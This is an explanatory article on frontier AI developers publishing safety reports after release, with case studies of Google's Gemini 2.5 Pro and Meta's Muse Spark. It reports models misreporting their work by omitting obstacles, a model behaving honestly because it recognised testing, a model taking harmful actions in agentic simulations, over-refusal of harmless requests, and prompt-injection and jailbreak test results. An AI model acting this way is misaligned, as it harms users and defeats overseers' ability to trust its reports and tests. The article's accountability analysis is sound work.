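# Follow-through on safety evaluations that frontier AI developers deferred past release

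## Safety reports, and what it means to defer an evaluation

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. When one of them releases a new model, it usually publishes a document describing how its staff tested the model for safety and what they found. Developers call this document a system card, a model card or a preparedness report. The term "safety report" covers all of these.

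A deferral is the release of a model while a safety test, a safety report or the repair of a known problem is still outstanding. Sometimes a developer opens a model to the public and publishes the safety report weeks later, sells access while some tests are still running, or ships a model with a known fault and a note that a repair will follow. Follow-through means that the developer later publishes or completes what it deferred, in a form that covers what it had left open.

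### What a safety report contains

Safety reports have no standard format, and their length varies even within a single release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents, counted 14 pages in the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 217 in its separate safety and security report (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the range of topics a safety report can cover. The card describes how OpenAI trained the model, whether the model handles harmful requests safely, and whether users can talk it out of its refusals (a "jailbreak"). Other chapters cover hidden instructions in a web page or file that hijack the model ("prompt injection"), invented facts, deception of users, and how well a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Another covers capabilities that could cause severe harm.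 Two outside bodies contributed tests: the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

The release decision depends most on that last subject. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges that the model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2), and says it applied the same biological safeguards as on two earlier models. Three weeks before, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had reached the same verdict on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Until such a report appears, people using the model don't know the test results, the developer's judgement, how confident the developer is in that judgement, or what it did about the risk.

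### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers describe these tests in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks they test for, the thresholds at which they act, and the actions they then take. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure step by step.

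OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. For each area, its staff write a threat model, an account of how someone could use a model to cause such harm. From this they derive two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human once connected to tools and equipment.

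Evaluators use proxies to test for such a threshold, because a direct test would mean trying to make a weapon. OpenAI's biology questions, developed by domain experts, follow five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. For its automated tests, the company decides in advance which score would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold.

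A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on these tests even if it knows the answers. Evaluators therefore test a variant that almost never refuses, run it at its highest settings, and give it the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. OpenAI still regards the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may later find better ways to draw out what the model can do. Because no model is ever fully tested, testing can be called unfinished only in relation to a list of tests that the developer, or someone with authority over it, has set.

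When automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order what it calls deep dives, which can be attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, or third-party evaluations (tests by an outside body). OpenAI describes some of this work as resource-intensive, and it is probably the part most likely to run past a planned launch date.

The results go into an internal Capabilities Report. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs a deep dive. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Models at High need sufficient safeguards before release,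 and those at Critical also need them during development. These steps do not include publishing a safety report, so a developer can follow all of them and still not have a public report on launch day.

Other developers take a similar approach but differ widely in how firmly they commit themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, which tests frontier models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release, and rules on when or how often to test each appeared in nine of the twelve. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. Google DeepMind asks whether its protections have brought the risk to an "appropriate level", which leaves much to judgement. xAI sets numerical limits, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in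 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement, but a numerical limit need not be strict. For honesty, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test named MASK.

A developer that is not ready can also hold a model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and from there to the public. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because there was not enough time to meet its safety standards.

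### What developers promised to publish, and when

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth of its eight items the companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Such a report should include:

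- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- significant limits on performance that affect where people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

Item six, where the companies made their actual promise, sets no deadline and does not contain the word "before". The preamble does include a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which it explains as testing them, assessing their risks and making the results public. A critic can read this as requiring publication before launch, but the preamble only states principles. A company that published its report six weeks after a release therefore missed no date in the text. It did fall short of the item's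 stated reason, that people should understand the limits of the systems they use.

Although the commitments refer to "all new significant model public releases", they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which they define by naming GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered. If it means the date of each new release, a developer need not publish a report for a model that is less powerful than the best rival at launch. Naming specific models supports the July 2023 reading, but the text does not settle the question.

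The second set of promises came ten months later, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and METR counts four more since. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, contains four passages about timing or publication.

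In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". In paragraph VII, they promise "public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also reaffirm current best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The only promise of publication with a date is that each company would publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France".

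The Seoul text sets a time for the testing but not for the safety report. Paragraph VII also does not clearly call for a separate report on each model, so a company could argue that a periodic account of its practices is enough. The promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check because it has a date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, at one point listed seven signatories that had not yet published a safety framework. By December 2025, METR included one of the seven, NVIDIA, among the twelve companies with a published policy.

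Some developers made further promises in their own frameworks. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to release information about its test results "for major deployments", including the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying, but again gives no date. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that OpenAI planned to publish its reports alongside each new model launch, which is a firmer promise than the one in the framework. Anthropic went further in version 2.2 of its framework, quoted by METR, where it promised summaries of its capability and safeguards reports "when we deploy a model". Outside researchers have since scored companies against the White House and Seoul pledges, and California's legislature has written a publication deadline into law.

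### Four gaps that critics run together

"Released without safety testing" is a common complaint about late safety reports. It can describe at least four situations, which call for different responses.

Sometimes the developer has finished its tests but not published the results. Its staff knew the results when they decided to release the model, and the safeguards may be in place and working. Users are still worse off, because they cannot tell which tasks the model handles badly or how cautious to be, and outside experts cannot check the tests for mistakes. This is the simplest gap for a regulator to close, because the document exists and an order to produce it would be enough.

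If the tests themselves are unfinished, publishing a report cannot supply the missing results, because the developer does not have them either. Any claim that the model lies below a capability threshold is then provisional, and users carry a risk that nobody has measured. A regulator has to ask whether the developer's own framework permitted the release, which depends on which test is missing. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests for every covered model before release, but requires a deep dive only if the Safety Advisory Group asks for one. An outsider who sees a model without a report cannot tell whether the tests are unfinished or just unpublished.

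A developer may also finish its tests and publish the results on time but leave a problem they revealed unresolved. OpenAI, for example, published a safety report for its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted what they refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks only partly solved the problem. Users are better off than they would be with a missing report, because they know to check the model's accounts of its own work more carefully. A regulator's concern is then whether the developer has promised a fix, by when, and how anyone would know that it worked. Some unresolved problems are more inconvenient than dangerous. Anthropic, for example, released Claude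 Opus 5.5 with filters that block some harmless requests, and wrote in its safety report that it was still working to reduce these false alarms.

The least visible gap is a standard that the developer has not yet written. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 did not specify what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, and it required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework as it approached a model at that level. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that the company was working on a further framework for "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. An ordinary user will hardly notice that a standard is missing, but the gap is serious for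 a regulator, who has nothing to hold the developer to. A developer that writes the standard after seeing the results can also fit it to them. A vague threshold has much the same effect as a missing one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold for biological weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it.

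### Lag, overrun, coverage and version

Three simple measures make it possible to compare one case of deferral with another.

- **Lag** is the number of days between first public access to a model and publication of its safety report.
- **Overrun** is the number of days between the promised date and actual delivery. Where the developer promised no date, nobody can calculate it.
- **Coverage** is the share of the promised items that the follow-up contains.

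In an invented example, a developer releases a model on 1 March and promises a safety report by 31 March. The report is meant to cover four items: tests on biology, cyberattacks and jailbreaks, and a third-party evaluation. It appears on 20 April without the third-party evaluation. The lag after release is 50 days, the overrun past the deadline is 20 days, and coverage is three out of four items, or 75%.

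Measuring overruns penalizes developers that name a date. If the invented company had promised a report "in due course", its lag would still be 50 days but it would have no overrun, so a record of overruns alone would favor the companies that promise least. Coverage counts all items equally, so a missing biology test lowers it as much as a missing table of minor scores. Coverage also depends on what counts as delivery. In the short model card for Gemini 4 Argon, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Google writes that its adversarial test results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That sentence reports an outcome but gives neither the scores nor the thresholds.

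The choice of start date can completely change the result. Developers often make a model available first as a preview, labelled "experimental", "preview" or "beta", and only later declare general availability, the stage at which the model counts as a finished product. Suppose that 1 March in the example was the start of a preview, that general availability followed on 10 April, and that the developer had promised a report within 30 days of "release".

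| Start date | Days until the report of 20 April | Against the 30-day promise |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, 1 March | 50 | 20 days late |
| General availability, 10 April | 10 | 20 days early |

The developer can say that it published the document ahead of schedule, and its critics can say that it was nearly three weeks late, depending on whether they count from general availability or from the preview. Lag here runs from first public access, even for a preview, because the public can use and misuse the model from that day. The argument for counting from general availability is that a preview model may still change, so a full report on it would soon be out of date.

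Developers alter models after release, and none of the three measures shows whether the follow-up tested the model that the public was using. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, is a separate safety report for an update to two models already on the market. If the invented developer had replaced its March model with an improved one on 10 April and tested only the replacement, its report could be complete in every item and still leave 40 days of public use undocumented.

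The tested version can also be stronger than the released one. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR tested an early version that, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". This is a cautious way to test for dangerous capabilities, since a weaker released model should pose less of that danger. It gives little assurance about refusals or honesty, which later training can improve or worsen. Jailbreak results also depend on a model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the results of a jailbreak test on one would not apply to the other. A difference between the tested and released versions is not a fault in itself, as long as the developer discloses it.

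The date on a safety report does not show when the tests took place. The report of 20 April might rest on tests from February, in which case the company knew the results at launch and was slow to publish. Or its staff might have run the tests in the second week of April, after six weeks of public use. The lag is 50 days either way. Testing can also take more than one round, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, explains that OpenAI ran further evaluations after an earlier assessment and placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as a result. The system card followed that work and is dated two days later. A reader needs the dates of the tests and the version each one used to tell late publication from late testing.

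## Gemini 2.5 Pro: safety documents promised for after the preview

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, free of charge and labelled "experimental". It claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests at the time. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and the full technical report, which it had tied to general availability, 84 days after the release.

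### Three weeks without a safety report

Within days, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help with biological weapons. Google's model was supposedly better than theirs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it was also more dangerous.

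A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, first told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson gave no date for the report and named two kinds of test. Google runs development evaluations during and after training. Assurance evaluations are run by staff outside the development team, who keep their test questions from the developers and mainly check whether the model breaks Google's content policies. Neither is a dangerous capability evaluation, so it was still unclear whether Google had tested the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it.

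A day later, the head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the model an "experimental" release, according to the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, an account by the campaign group PauseAI.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, two weeks after the "forthcoming" statement. Most of the short document describes the model's design and benchmark scores. Its safety scores are in one table, which compares the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests. Google reported a 3.6% fall in rule violations in text conversations, for example, but not how often either model broke the rules. The card lists tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the work done "prior to release" but gives no results from them. The main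 safety limitations it discloses are that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound preachy.

The April card only partly covered the four things the White House commitments ask for. It had some safety evaluations and a general paragraph on the model's limits, but no results on dangerous capabilities or on fairness and bias, and none from adversarial testing.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives his two possible explanations for the gaps. Google might not have finished its safety tests, even by mid-April, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. Google confirmed in the card that its technical report would wait for general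 availability. But it gave no dates for its dangerous capability tests, so they might also have been unfinished, as Bankston suspected.

### The dangerous capability report that was "coming soon"

Google made three promises in the April card:

- a detailed technical report once per model family, the next one after the 2.5 series became generally available;
- further reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences";
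- one of those reports "coming soon".

None of the promises had a date, so there is no overrun to report.

The dangerous capability results came first, in a longer version of the model card rather than a separate report. PauseAI dates an update of the card to 28 April, and Howays (2025), a site that summarised reporting by TIME magazine, describes a 17-page safety document of the same date. The next version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) as updated on 9 May, supports that dating. It lists corrections to a figure and a table entry in the dangerous capability results, so an earlier version must have contained them. If 28 April is right, the results appeared 12 days after the "coming soon" statement and 34 days after the public began using the model.

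The results cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; and "deceptive alignment", by which Google means a model's ability to escape human control by stealth. Google sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, for each area. For weapons, experts judged the model's answers to questions about separate steps of an attack and found them more detailed than earlier models' answers, but not enough to get someone through the key bottlenecks. In the deception tests, the model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 that required it to understand its own situation. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the thresholds, though its cyber results passed an early-warning level.

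Google also said it had expected this outcome because its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a threshold. As a safety margin, Google sets its warning levels well below the thresholds. If a model stays under the warning level, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the threshold. A company that works this way can release a new model before it finishes a new round, so Google's claim to have tested before release and Bankston's suspicion of unfinished tests could both be true. The method is reasonable if capabilities grow steadily between rounds, but less so for a model that its developer advertises as a large step forward.

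### How the card changed between April and May

By 9 May Google had removed the sentence that promised additional reports on dangerous capabilities. It had met the "coming soon" part of that promise, but it also removed the promise of regular reports. Google replaced the sentence with only a statement that it might update model cards from time to time.

Google also changed how it described the timing of its evaluations and adversarial tests. In April it wrote that it had held them "prior to release". In May it left out the words about release and wrote that it had conducted them to improve the model and inform decisions. In both cards, it described some of the tests as running during and after training. The change need not be an admission that the April statement was wrong, since the May card also covers a newer version of the model and tests that Google ran on it.

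Google also revised scores for a model that had not changed. Both columns below compare the 25 March version with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A larger decrease is better in the first three rows, and a larger increase is better in the last two.

| Automated test | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Rule violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Rule violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
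| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google said it had computed the later scores with new and improved tests, which makes them hard to compare with those in earlier cards. The later scores showed less than half the safety improvement over the model's predecessor that the April card had reported on images and on following instructions, but nearly twice the improvement on text.

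Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests for the new version in the May card, a preview released on 6 May. It marked the entries for weapons, AI research and deception "N/A" because it inferred from the March version's results that the new version was unlikely to reach a threshold.

### The technical report of June

Google published the full report on 17 June, the same day it made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available, according to its own pages. Doshi (2025), in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, announced that 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash were generally available and referred readers to the technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which has the same date. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that the longer report seemed to have appeared in late June, months after the full version of the model.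 "Late June" may refer to the model card, which Google revised again on 27 June.

| Document | Date in 2025 | Lag from public access (25 March) | Against general availability (17 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model card | 16 April | 22 days | 62 days early |
| Card with dangerous capability results | 28 April | 34 days | 50 days early |
| Card covering the 6 May version | 9 May | 45 days | 39 days early |
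| Technical report | 17 June | 84 days | same day |

By Google's own rule, then, nothing was late.

The report filled most of the gaps that the April card had left. Google ran its full set of dangerous capability evaluations, again concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached any threshold, and added results on bias. It also published adversarial tests that neither the April nor the May card contains. In one, Google hid instructions in an email, asked the model to summarise it, and checked whether the model would send the user's private data to an attacker. The most successful of three automated attacks worked against 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of 500 scenarios.

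Some of the report's evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Google ran the deception tests on the March version. The outside groups it hired tested the 6 May preview, which was already public, but not the final model. Google did not name the groups, describing them only as civil society and commercial organisations. It arranged no outside tests of the Flash models, saying it reserves such tests for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability.

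### How the labels moved the deadline

Google first called the model "experimental" and then "preview", and promised to publish its full report once neither label applied. The public could use the model under both labels. PauseAI records that anyone could use the experimental version for free, and Google was also promoting the preview to American college students. In *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post written before June, Google announced that 2.5 Flash was open to everyone in its Gemini app and that general availability would follow in early June. Doshi said on 17 June that companies such as Snap had already been using the latest versions in their products for weeks.

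The labels did not track changes in the model either. The card of 16 April is headed "Preview", but Google took its benchmark scores from the experimental version of 25 March, and in May it renamed the model in the card "Experimental (03-25)". The first card therefore describes the same model that people had been using for three weeks. In *Gemini 2.5*, another Google post, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) confirmed that the generally available 2.5 Pro was identical to the preview of 5 June, and 2.5 Flash to the preview of 20 May. The public therefore had access to the final Pro model for 12 days, and the final Flash model for 28, before Google declared them generally available.

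Google had some reason to wait, since it replaced the March version after six weeks and replaced it again a month later. That was a good reason to postpone a long technical report, but not to publish nothing, because Google could update a model card with each version. It did so in May, three days after releasing the new version.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, also had no model card, although Google had made it generally available before 2.5 Pro came out. By Google's reasoning, its documents were already due. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these documents, dates the 2.0 Flash card 15 April 2025, one day before the first 2.5 Pro card. That date fits the criticism but doesn't prove it, because the list shows when Google last revised a card, not when it first published one.

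Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) relays a complaint by the AI policy expert Thomas Woodside that Google had last reported dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Google had tested Gemini 2.0, as it later explained when it relied on those tests for 2.5. But it did not publish a full technical report on the 2.0 models until 17 June 2025, when it covered them together with the 2.5 family. An "experimental" label cannot explain that delay, because Gemini 2.0 was a finished product. In early 2025 Google was slow to document its models, whether or not it called them experimental.

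### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

Whether Google broke its promises depends on which promise is meant. The White House commitments cover 2.5 Pro on either reading of their scope, since Google had said that the model beat its rivals, and they make no exception for experimental models. But they set no deadline, and by June Google had published a report that addressed all four required topics. The code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023 also sets no deadline in the passage Nolan and Kahn quote, which calls for public reports on systems' capabilities and limits. The wording of these commitments therefore supported Google when it told Fortune in April that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate", but the delay is harder to reconcile with their purpose of informing users.

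British politicians took up the Seoul commitments of 2024. On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of violating them. TIME named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. According to Nolan, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and made three demands:

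- Google should define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- it should publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for all future releases;
- for each release, it should name the government agencies and other outside testers involved and say exactly when they tested.

If Google accepted the definition of deployment, it could no longer put off its documents by calling a model a preview.

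PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I of the Seoul text, which covers assessing risks before deployment. It rightly goes no further, because publishing a report late does not prove that the testing was late. PauseAI does allege an explicit violation of paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked directly whether the British or American government had tested 2.5 Pro. The updated model card mentioned "third party external testers" and the June report described their work, but neither document named them.

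Google's reply to the letter partly filled this gap. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers". According to Howays, Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with three other outside testers, including Apollo Research, but all of this sharing took place after the March release.

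If that is accurate, Google answered the question about governments 157 days after the public got the model. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so Google can say it eventually complied, but it had spent months declining to answer a question it had promised to answer. The outside tests may have improved later versions, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model in March, so Google's defence that it tested before release must rest on its internal tests.

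### Gemini 3 Pro and later models

Google had already begun to handle some releases differently. When it presented Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro, it announced that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) followed on 1 August. (An update to Deep Think in February 2026 led to a different dispute, over whether it needed a new safety report at all.)

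Google released the model card for Gemini 3 Pro together with the model in November 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to it in his launch-day post. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) begins with a note that it contains more essential information than earlier cards did. The company also published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document on its Frontier Safety Framework tests, which explains, among other things, how the company identified the ways someone might use the model to help make a weapon. In form, this is the kind of report on dangerous capabilities that Google had promised in April 2025 and then dropped from its card.

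Google kept up this timing for at least some of its 2026 models. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, covered the launch of the last of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September 2026. Counting back 106 days puts the launch of the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 19 May. Google DeepMind lists model cards for the two models under those same dates. The card for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is dated 21 July. According to Shao, Google's newest Pro model was repeatedly delayed, so it has no users and needs no safety report yet.

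Frequent releases have brought a different inconvenience. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and for the acceptable use rules. This can help Google publish the card on time, but users have to read two documents to learn about one model and trust that what Google wrote about the older one still applies.

Gemini 4 Argon has a long safety and security report, and far more documentation than 2.5 Pro had in its first weeks. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first. Google DeepMind's list dates the model card 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, but that could be the date of a revision. Calculating the lag between public release and the model card would also require the date the public first got access.

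## Safety reports published weeks after launch at Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI have also released models weeks before the dates on their safety reports. Meta put Muse Spark into its products on 8 April 2026 and announced a safety report on the model, but the report is dated 28 April, 20 days later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report or a date for one. The model card is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release.

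Neither company named a publication date, so neither report can be measured against a deadline. Meta did describe what its report would contain, so outsiders can check whether the report covers it. Grok 4's model card can only be compared with xAI's later cards and with what other developers publish.

### Muse Spark's launch and the date of its report

Muse Spark is the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta created in 2025, and it runs Meta AI, the company's assistant. On launch day, people could use the model on the assistant's website and in its app (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta planned to extend it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger over the following weeks, so its potential audience was about to grow while the full safety results were missing.

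Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages, is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch post, although that date may be that of a revision. The launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), summarises the model's safety results in a few paragraphs. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta also dated 8 April, presents "Safety & Preparedness Reports" as a new kind of document. Neither post gives a publication date for the full report. By late May the launch post said that the full results "are available" in the report, but Meta could have edited the post, so this wording doesn't prove that the report was available on 8 April. Kahn took the safety findings from the launch post and mentioned no separate report, which is consistent with the later date.

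Meta disclosed in the report that it had given early versions of the model to a small percentage of its products' users before the launch. Before giving them access, it had made a preliminary safety assessment and switched on its chemical and biological safeguards. The report came more than 20 days after those users got access, but Meta did not say how much more.

### "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after

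The report's main finding concerns chemical and biological weapons. Under Meta's safety framework, a model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of several threat scenarios, which Meta groups under three outcomes:

- **CB-1:** people with low or moderate skill obtain weapons of low or medium impact;
- **CB-2:** highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones;
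- **CB-3:** highly skilled people develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

(Anthropic uses similar labels differently. Its CB-2 covers novel weapons, so it is closer to Meta's CB-3.)

One group of Meta's tests on Muse Spark measured scientific knowledge and laboratory skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The model scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virus experiments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports an average of 22.1% for human experts. The other group covered bottlenecks, the steps at which someone trying to make or use a weapon would probably get stuck. Muse Spark scored 92% on bottlenecks in practical execution, 66.7% on chemical threats and 50% on biological ones.

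Meta concluded from these results that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack if it released the model without safeguards, so it classed the unprotected model as high risk. This rule is cautious, and the classification does not mean Meta had shown that the model would enable an attack. Muse Spark's results were also in line with those of its rivals. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% on the virology test and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9%. A freely downloadable model that Meta did not name matched Muse Spark on practical execution and slightly beat it on the biological bottlenecks.

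Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", the level its framework requires for release. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who keep trying, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. Meta AI refused 98% of a set of biological requests that should be refused, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta withheld the full list of safeguards because publishing it could help people get around them.

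### What launch-day readers did not know

Kahn reported the 98% figure on launch day. In its launch post, Meta said Muse Spark was "within safe margins" in every category of severe risk it had measured, given how it was deploying the model. Neither the post nor Kahn's article mentioned the "high risk" finding.

Meta's assurance was consistent with the company's later report because the assurance described the model with safeguards in place. A jailbreak gains an attacker almost nothing if a model contains too little information to help make a weapon. But Muse Spark's safety depended on refusals and monitoring, so people outside Meta needed to know how easily an attacker could get past them.

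Meta's safety report on Muse Spark included a test result that the launch post had left out. Automated attackers that adapted their approach over several turns of conversation got the model to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The result doesn't directly measure weapons risk, because the test covered disallowed requests in general and Meta ran it on the model alone, without the extra filters in Meta AI. It is still a reason for outside experts to examine the safeguards, and they had little to examine until the report appeared.

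Meta was more open about Muse Spark's "evaluation awareness". It disclosed in the launch post that Apollo Research had found the highest rate it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested and reasoned that it should behave honestly for that reason, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Meta wrote that this might have affected a small subset of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In the later report, Meta gave the number as 3 of 20 and noted that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

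Meta disclosed other poor results only in the report. In one series of simulations, researchers have a model work with some independence and put it in situations where harming someone would serve its goals. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta considered this acceptable partly because Meta AI did not yet let the model act with that much independence. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a chat assistant, but customers considering the model for more autonomous work would have wanted the figure at launch.

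### Whether the report covered what Meta had announced

Meta had said that its reports would detail its risk assessments, its evaluation results, the reasons for its deployment decisions, and limitations it was still working on. The Muse Spark report contains a risk assessment and the reasons for deployment, and names the two officials with the most say in the risk verdict, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. It also describes limitations, such as the model's weakness against persistent jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in material it reads.

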